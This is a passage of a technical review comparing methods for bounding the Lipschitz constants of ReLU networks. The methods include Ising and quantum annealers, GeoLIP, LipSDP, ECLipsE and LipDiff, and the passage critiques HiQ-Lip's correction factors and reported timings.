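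The times may not cover the same work. Wei and colleagues report 0.464 milliseconds per run for a QBoson machine with 100 usable variables. That is about five times the 0.09 milliseconds reported in the HiQ-Lip test, even though the HiQ-Lip problem was larger. The HiQ-Lip test may have used a newer machine, or its time may cover only part of a run. The HiQ-Lip paper does not state whether the time includes sending the problem to the machine and reading out the answer.

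The quality of the solutions also raises doubts about the simulated annealing. The machine's result was 116% better, so annealing reached less than half its value. For a problem with 500 variables and a run of half a second, this suggests a poorly tuned program more than a limit of the method.

There is no Lipschitz estimate or total running time for a complete run with the hardware. The merging, projection and gain calculations would still run on an ordinary computer, so making the subproblem solver 5,000 times faster would speed up the whole method by less than that. He and colleagues also describe the hardware results as "tighter", but a better solution to their QUBO has a lower energy and therefore gives a larger estimate, whereas a tighter upper bound would be smaller.

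### Ising machines against classical heuristics

Comparisons on general max-cut problems give a better idea of what these machines can do, though the machines' makers were involved in most of them. Wei and colleagues tested QBoson's machine on a ring of 100 vertices, with an added edge between each vertex and the one opposite. The machine found the best cut in 55% of runs. Simulated annealing, which took 120 milliseconds per run, found it in 2%.

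The usual way to combine speed and reliability is the time to solution, the time needed for a 99% chance of at least one success. *Adaptive controllable architecture of analog Ising machine* (2026) gives the formula

time to solution = time per run × log(0.01) / log(1 − P),

where P is the chance of success in one run. The Ising machine needs about six runs, or 2.7 milliseconds. Simulated annealing needs about 228 runs, or 27 seconds, which is 10,000 times as long. But this graph is easy for an exact method. One can go round the ring one pair of opposite vertices at a time, remembering only the best cut for each way of labelling the first pair and the current one. That takes a few thousand additions, which a computer can do in well under a millisecond.

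As the share of possible edges present in random graphs rose from 1.7% to about 40%, the machine's success rate fell from over 80% to a little over 40%. The digit classifier's graph has a similar share of edges, 37%, but it has ten times as many nodes, and its weights have many different sizes.

Shaglel and colleagues, four of whom work for Fujitsu, carried out a much larger comparison. They tested the Digital Annealer against the best of 37 classical heuristics for each graph size and density. The time limit for each graph was the time a simple local search needed for 1,500 random starts. The second-generation machine found a better cut on 511 of 738 graphs and an equal one on 88. After the researchers corrected how the third-generation machine rounds the weights, it did better on 566 of 819 graphs and equally well on 135.

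On 58% of those 819 graphs, the two cuts differed by at most 0.2%. The machine also searched in parallel while each classical program used a single processor thread, and the comparison included no classical programs that run on GPUs. The machine stores weights as integers, and many of its losses were on graphs with fractional weights, like those that neural networks produce. Rounding should matter less for a graph of about a thousand nodes, because the machine uses 64-bit weights at that size.

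The evidence of an advantage is weaker for quantum annealers. Ohal and Boulanger report that D-Wave's machine did better than classical methods only on rugged problems, where the effect of changing one variable varies greatly from one solution to another. But their measure of ruggedness depends on the scale of the weights. To test their theory, they drew random problems with 128 variables and increased the standard deviation of the weights. This is equivalent to multiplying every weight by the same number, which changes neither the best solution nor the relative heights of the barriers between solutions. The improvement they saw may therefore come from how the hardware handles small weights rather than from tunnelling.

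Another group had reported that the time needed to find an approximate solution grows more slowly with problem size for D-Wave's annealer than for the best classical heuristic. *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization* (2025) repeated the comparison with simulated bifurcation, a classical algorithm that updates nearly all the variables at once. Simulated bifurcation's running time grew at a similar rate to the annealer's, and in some cases more slowly, so the reported quantum advantage disappeared.

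Conventional electronics have also outperformed coherent Ising machines. *Probabilistic Computing Optimization of Complex Spin-Glass Topologies* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which a restricted Boltzmann machine on a programmable chip solved dense max-cut problems with up to 200 nodes. It was about 150 times faster than a coherent Ising machine, and 10 to 20 times faster than classical programs on ordinary processors. A restricted Boltzmann machine has two groups of variables, with connections only between the groups. It updates each group in turn at random, with probabilities that depend on the other group, which is a noisy version of alternating maximisation. The Lipschitz graph has the same two-group structure, so it looks like a natural candidate for such a chip.

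The number of variables may soon stop being the main obstacle. *Spatially multiplexed opto-electronic Ising machine with single-shot parallel readout of 100,000 spins* (2026) describes a machine with about a hundred times as many variables as the digit classifier needs. In one test, the machine took 17 steps to find the best solution for a square grid, which is a checkerboard. Ordinary algorithms also solve that problem quickly. The researchers also tried harder graphs from standard collections, which are a better guide. A large machine that accepts dense graphs with arbitrary weights would make HiQ-Lip's merging steps unnecessary.

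### What a fair test would need

A fair test for Lipschitz constants would give every method the same trained networks and the same objective, including the extra node. It should include alternating maximisation with restarts, the one-sign search of Karapetyan and Punnen, and a well-tuned parallel version of simulated annealing. Shaglel and colleagues add that the choice of problems should not favour any solver and that reported times should include tuning. For a hybrid method, the reported time should cover everything from reading the weights to returning a pattern. *Adaptive controllable architecture of analog Ising machine* warns that "run time" in this field sometimes means the time variable of a simulated equation rather than elapsed time.

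Measures of solution quality also need careful interpretation. When the best solution is unknown, researchers often accept any result within some tolerance, or report where its energy lies between the lowest and highest possible energies. For the Lipschitz graph, these two extremes have the same size and opposite signs, because reversing all the input signs reverses the sign of the energy. A random labelling therefore scores about 50%, and a score of 95% means the value is 10% below the maximum.

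Researchers should publish the activation patterns as well as the values, as Shaglel and colleagues did with their cuts. Anyone could then check a claimed lower bound with one multiplication by A, which would have exposed the impossible values at 8 and 16 units. Reporting the SDP bound too would show how much the lower bound could still improve. At 256 hidden units, a good search could raise the lower bound from the sampled value towards the SDP bound in seconds, with or without quantum hardware.

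## What happens when the network has more than one hidden layer?

With more than one hidden layer, finding the formal constant is no longer a max-cut problem, because each term of the objective multiplies three or more variables. Semidefinite programs still give upper bounds on the formal constant, but nobody has proved how close these bounds are to it. On the digit classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested, the bound is 1.7 times the largest sampled gradient norm for two hidden layers and 7.4 times for seven.

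### A cut problem on a three-way array

A network with two hidden layers has the form

f(x) = u·ReLU(V ReLU(Wx + b₁) + b₂),

where V holds the weights between the two hidden layers. Let y be the activation pattern of the first hidden layer and z that of the second. The gradient is Wᵀdiag(y)Vᵀdiag(z)u. Its i-th entry adds up the products of weights along every path from input i to the output, counting a path only if both of its hidden units are on. Writing the ℓ1 norm with signs s, as before, gives

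formal constant = max Σ T_ijk·sᵢ·yⱼ·z_k, where T_ijk = W_ji·V_kj·u_k.

For a small example, let p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and let f(x) = ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(p − q). The gradient is

(z₁ − z₂)y₁(1, 1) + (z₁ + z₂)y₂(1, −1).

If both second-layer units are on, the contributions of p cancel and those of q double. The gradient is then (2, −2), whose norm of 4 is the largest any pattern gives. Whether turning on a first-layer unit increases the norm now depends on which second-layer units are on, as well as on its neighbours.

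A digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units has 784 × 64 × 64, or about 3.2 million, such terms. Each further hidden layer adds a variable to every term. With seven hidden layers of 64 units, there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ terms, each the product of eight variables. The graph of the one-layer problem becomes a hypergraph, whose edges join three or more nodes.

Wang and colleagues describe the two-layer case as essentially a cut-norm problem for a three-way array. One picks a set of indices along each of the array's three directions, rather than a set of rows and a set of columns, and adds up the entries where the sets meet. In 2022 they called it an open problem whether any algorithm approximates this cut norm to within a constant factor for every array.

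For arbitrary arrays, no fast algorithm can approximate the maximum within a constant factor unless P = NP. This follows from Håstad's 2001 theorem about systems of equations that each involve three 0/1 variables. If we relabel the values as +1 and −1, each equation fixes the sign of a product of three variables. We multiply each of the N products by the sign its equation requires and add the results. The sum is the number of satisfied equations minus the number of violated ones. Its maximum is close to N if nearly all the equations can hold at once, and close to 0 if barely more than half can. An algorithm with any constant factor could therefore distinguish the two kinds of system, which Håstad proved to be NP-hard.

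In Håstad's systems the three variables come from a single pool, whereas a network has separate groups for inputs and for each hidden layer. Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization*, explain that separating the groups changes the maximum by at most a constant factor. Switching a group from +1/−1 to 0/1 changes it by at most another factor of 2, so the conclusion also holds for the three-way cut norm. Khot and Naor (2007), in *Linear equations modulo 2 and the L1 diameter of convex bodies*, had already proved a stronger result for the single-pool version, ruling out approximation even within some factors that grow with the number of variables n, assuming that some NP problems can't be solved in slightly more than polynomial time.

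The best known approximation factor for arbitrary arrays is of order √(n/log n). For the digit classifier, with 784 inputs and 128 hidden units, this is about 12, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Khot and Naor's algorithm gives a lower bound on the maximum. Hsieh and colleagues achieve the same factor by rounding a semidefinite program, which also gives an upper bound.

A network's array has more structure than an arbitrary one, though. Every path through unit j of the first hidden layer enters with a weight W_ji and leaves with a weight V_kj·u_k, so for fixed j the entries T_ijk form a matrix of rank 1. Wang and colleagues point this out but don't know how to use it in a proof. The hardness results for arbitrary arrays don't automatically apply to networks, so a constant-factor method for the formal constant of deep networks may still exist. Its factor could not be below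 K_G, the threshold for one hidden layer, because passing the output of any one-hidden-layer network through one more ReLU adds a layer and leaves the formal constant unchanged.

### Turning it back into a QUBO

A QUBO allows products of only two variables. The standard remedy is to introduce a new 0/1 variable p_jk for each product yⱼz_k, which turns the term into T_ijk·sᵢ·p_jk. To make p_jk equal the product, one subtracts the penalty

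M(yⱼz_k − 2yⱼp_jk − 2z_k·p_jk + 3p_jk).

The expression in brackets is 0 when p_jk = yⱼz_k and at least 1 otherwise. M has to be larger than any increase in the objective that a wrong value of p_jk could produce, which is at most the sum of |T_ijk| over all inputs i.

Two hidden layers of 64 units each need 4,096 new variables, one for each connection between the layers, in addition to the original 912. He et al. estimate that the number of new variables grows like the square of the total number of hidden units, which they consider impractical beyond two or three layers. The penalties also make the problem harder for analogue machines, which have to represent large penalty weights and small network weights at the same time.

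### GeoLIP's bound for deep networks

GeoLIP avoids high-degree products by following a perturbation through the network. Suppose the sum entering a hidden unit changes by r and the unit's output changes by v. A ReLU passes on between none and all of a change, so

v(r − v) ≥ 0.

The change r is a weighted sum of the changes in the layer below, so this condition is quadratic however deep the network is. The input changes satisfy δᵢ² ≤ 1, and the objective is the change in the final score. The optimal value of this problem is exactly the formal constant. GeoLIP relaxes the problem to an SDP by replacing the changes with vectors, and the dual has one multiplier for each input and each hidden unit. For seven hidden layers of 64 units, the matrix has 1,233 rows, the same number as for a single hidden layer of 448 units. In the small example above, the SDP gives the exact constant, 4, while the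 product of the layer norms is 8.

Wang and colleagues trained deeper MNIST classifiers with 64 units in every hidden layer. They count layers of weights, so their eight-layer network has seven hidden layers.

| Layers of weights | Sampling (lower bound) | GeoLIP (upper bound) | Norm product (upper bound) | GeoLIP's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 311.88 | 529.42 | 9,023.65 | 120.9 |
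| 7 | 1,168.8 | 5,156.5 | 14.23 million | 284.3 |
| 8 | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | 82.37 million | 329.5 |

At eight layers, the norm product is almost 10,000 times GeoLIP's bound, which makes it too loose to be useful for certification. GeoLIP's bound is 7.4 times the sampled value, and the cause of this gap is unclear. Sampling may miss the steepest regions. The relaxation may also become looser with depth, because each layer adds another place where the vectors can point in different directions.

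The formal constant may be far above the true one. With one hidden layer whose units all switch at different boundaries, the ratio of the formal constant to the true one is at most twice the number of units. With two hidden layers, there is no such limit. For example, the network ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is zero everywhere because the outer ReLU never receives a positive number, so its true constant is 0, but its formal constant is 1. Trained networks are unlikely to be this extreme, but their second-layer units also receive only nonnegative inputs, which can make many combinations of activation patterns impossible.

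Wang and colleagues leave open whether the multi-layer SDP has any approximation guarantee that holds for every network.

LiPopt, the alternative based on polynomial optimisation, needs certificates whose degree is at least the number of weight layers. A network with two hidden layers has three weight layers, so it needs degree at least 3, which for 912 variables gives about a billion products. Neither Wang and colleagues nor He and colleagues obtained a LiPopt result for any network with more than one hidden layer.

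### Multiplying bounds for blocks of layers

An approach that needs less computation is to split the network into blocks of consecutive layers, bound the Lipschitz constant of each block, and multiply the bounds. The product is a valid bound for the whole network because the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, which Luo and colleagues prove for every ℓp norm. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the bound for a block with several outputs must cover the largest change in any of them, so the method computes one constant per output and keeps the largest.

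In the small example, the first block computes p and q, each of which has constant 2. The second block computes ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(p − q), which also has constant 2 as a function of p and q. The product of the two blocks' constants is 4, which is the exact value for the whole network.

The product of the blocks' constants is too large when the worst cases for consecutive blocks cannot occur together. In ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), which is the absolute value of x, the first block has constant 1 because a change of 1 in x changes each of its outputs by at most 1. The second block has constant 2, attained when both of its inputs rise together. But no change in x raises both, so the whole network has constant 1, while the product is 2. These overestimates multiply with every split, and the norm product is the extreme case because it splits the network after every layer of weights.

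*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, an SDP method for the Euclidean norm, and split deep networks into sub-networks of five layers each. According to *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024), splitting between layers helps with deep networks but not with wide ones, because each sub-network still contains whole layers.

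### HiQ-Lip's correction factors

For deeper networks, HiQ-Lip builds a matrix for each pair of consecutive layers, folds the output weights into the last matrix, and searches for the ∞→1 norm of each. It then multiplies the results and divides by a correction factor. For a network with d layers of weights, this factor is 2^(d−2) in variant A and 2^(d−2)·d^(d−3) in variant B.

He and colleagues tested both variants on MNIST classifiers with 64 units in each hidden layer.

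| Layers of weights | Sampling (lower bound) | GeoLIP (upper bound) | HiQ-Lip A | HiQ-Lip B | Norm product (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 331.12 | 465.11 | 477.47 | 477.47 | 8,036.51 |
| 4 | 454.73 | 923.13 | 3,246.37 | 1,093.05 | 52,420.62 |
| 5 | 547.11 | 1,462.58 | 26,132.45 | 1,513.34 | 327,219.23 |

| Layers of weights | HiQ-Lip's time (seconds) | GeoLIP's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
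| 3 | 6.46 | 784.69 |
| 4 | 8.76 | 969.79 |
| 5 | 13.31 | 1,101.30 |

The values of variant B are within about 20% of GeoLIP's. They are not upper bounds in general, although He and colleagues call them accurate and tight upper bounds. A chain of single neurons is a counterexample. The network f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x)) has three layers of weights, all equal to 1. It equals x for positive x, so its true and formal constants are both 1. Each pair of layers has an ∞→1 norm of 1, and both variants divide the product of these norms by 2, which gives 1/2. With four layers, the constant is still 1, but variant A returns 1/4 and variant B returns 1/16. With five layers, they return 1/8 and 1/200. The searches find the exact norms here, so the error comes entirely from the correction factors.

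Replacing a 0/1 pattern y with (1 + t)/2, where t has entries +1 or −1, does introduce a factor of ½ per layer, but that factor multiplies the whole sum 1 + t. These formulas seem to keep the ½ and drop the constant term, which can make the result too small.

He and colleagues introduced the additional factor in variant B because variant A gave much larger values than GeoLIP, so the fact that B's values are close to GeoLIP's on the same kind of network is weak evidence for the formula. The reported numbers also don't fit the formula. The additional factor d^(d−3) is 4 at four layers and 25 at five, which would turn variant A's values into 812 and 1,045, not the reported 1,093 and 1,513. Separate runs of the search might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't mention any.

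Without a correction factor, the product of the ∞→1 norms is a valid upper bound if each norm is exact or overestimated. Removing the factor from variant A gives about 955, 12,985 and 209,060 for the three networks. These figures are not certified upper bounds, because a search for an ∞→1 norm may stop below the maximum. At five layers, the product is 143 times GeoLIP's bound.

The published version adds two theoretical claims. The first is that each layer's subproblem has the 0.878 guarantee of Goemans and Williamson's max-cut algorithm. That guarantee requires nonnegative weights, but the weights here have mixed signs. For the ∞→1 norm, the best guarantee known for a fast algorithm is about 56% of the maximum. The second claim is that variant B's coefficient "tightens" GeoLIP's bound by 15% on eight-layer networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. However,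 the formula doesn't ensure that the smaller number is still an upper bound.

The reported speed-up of more than 120 times at three layers compares HiQ-Lip's 6.46 seconds with the 785 seconds GeoLIP took in the same test. Wang and colleagues needed only 121 seconds to run GeoLIP on a network of the same shape on their own workstation, and against that time HiQ-Lip would be about 19 times faster. HiQ-Lip itself took 29.66 seconds on a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units. The three-layer network contains a pair of layers of the same size plus another pair, yet it took less than a quarter of that time. He and colleagues don't explain why.

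### Semidefinite programs for larger networks

Most work on larger networks starts from LipSDP, which is for Euclidean perturbations. Wang and colleagues expand its matrix to show that its constraints for the hidden layers are the same as GeoLIP's. But LipSDP limits the total squared change in the inputs, whereas GeoLIP limits the change in each input separately.

The original LipSDP paper offered several versions of the method, and the most precise one gave values that nearly matched a simple lower bound. Patricia Pauli and colleagues later showed that this version can fail to give an upper bound. The version now in use has one multiplier per hidden unit, and Wang and colleagues' derivation confirms that it gives a valid upper bound.

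*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single large constraint with several small ones without changing the bound. Each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so the large matrix has nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and right next to it. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each involve only two neighbouring layers. GeoLIP's matrix has the same chain structure, so the split would work for ℓ∞ perturbations too. For the eight-layer digit classifier, it would replace the matrix of 1,233 rows with one of 848 rows, for the inputs and the first hidden layer, and seven with at most 128 rows each. The saving grows with depth, but a wide layer still needs a large matrix.

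*ECLipsE* works through the layers in order. Eliminating the first layer from the matrix leaves a smaller matrix that summarises the first layer's effect on the second, and the process repeats up to the output. One version solves an SDP the size of a single layer at each step, and a faster version replaces each SDP with a closed formula. On deeper networks, computing time fell by a factor of up to several thousand. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that the method's memory use does not grow with depth, because it carries only a few matrices from one layer to the next. Some newer variants need little more than approximate matrix norms and often give tighter bounds than the fast version. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* extends the approach to local bounds by allowing a different range of slopes for each unit. Its bounds approach the exact size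 of the gradient as the region shrinks.

Memory is the main obstacle for wide networks, because standard SDP solvers store and factorise very large matrices. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs for Lipschitz Constant*, remove the matrix constraint and add a penalty to the objective instead:

minimise ζ + ρ × max(0, largest eigenvalue of C).

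Here ζ is the original objective, and C is the matrix that must have no positive eigenvalue. If ρ is large enough, the penalised problem has the same minimum as the original. To find a sufficient ρ, the paper adds constraints that every perturbation already satisfies, which cap the change in each hidden unit at the product of the norms up to that unit. These constraints limit the trace of the matrix in the partner program, and that limit is a sufficient value for ρ.

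Ordinary machine-learning software can then minimise the new objective by gradient descent. The Lanczos algorithm can approximate the largest eigenvalue by multiplying C by vectors, without storing C in full. The tool, LipDiff, can start from the norm product and improve on it, so a user can stop at any time. However, Lanczos approximates the eigenvalue from below, so a rigorous certificate would need an accurate eigenvalue calculation at the end.

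In a sample run that Wang and colleagues published with the code, LipDiff took 9.8 seconds to compute a bound of 4.98 for an MNIST classifier with about 200,000 parameters. The standard solver took 47 seconds and gave 4.82, which is about 3% tighter. LipDiff's larger advantage is that it can handle bigger networks. It produced bounds for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, while the 2024 paper reports that the methods based on chordal sparsity could not handle practical networks even for CIFAR-10.

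These large-scale methods are designed for Euclidean perturbations, but one can use any of them for ℓ∞ perturbations by rescaling the inputs. One multiplies each input xᵢ by √τᵢ, where τ₁, …, τ_d are positive numbers that add up to 1, and divides its outgoing weights by √τᵢ so that the network's output stays the same. If no original input changes by more than 1, the rescaled inputs change by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. A Euclidean bound for the rescaled network is therefore an ℓ∞ bound for the original one.

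Making all the τᵢ equal gives the usual conversion factor of √d, which is 28 for a digit classifier with 784 input pixels. Other choices can give a much tighter bound. If the network ignores all but one pixel, equal τᵢ make the bound 28 times too large, while putting nearly all the weight on that pixel removes almost all of the excess. With LipSDP as the Euclidean method, the best choice of the τᵢ gives exactly GeoLIP's bound, because the τᵢ then serve as GeoLIP's input multipliers. A solver such as LipDiff could in principle adjust the τᵢ by gradient descent along with the other multipliers.

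Nobody seems to have tried this at scale. Researchers applied Euclidean SDP bounds to ImageNet networks in 2024, but the deepest network in the published GeoLIP and HiQ-Lip tables is still the eight-layer digit classifier from 2022, with 448 hidden units.
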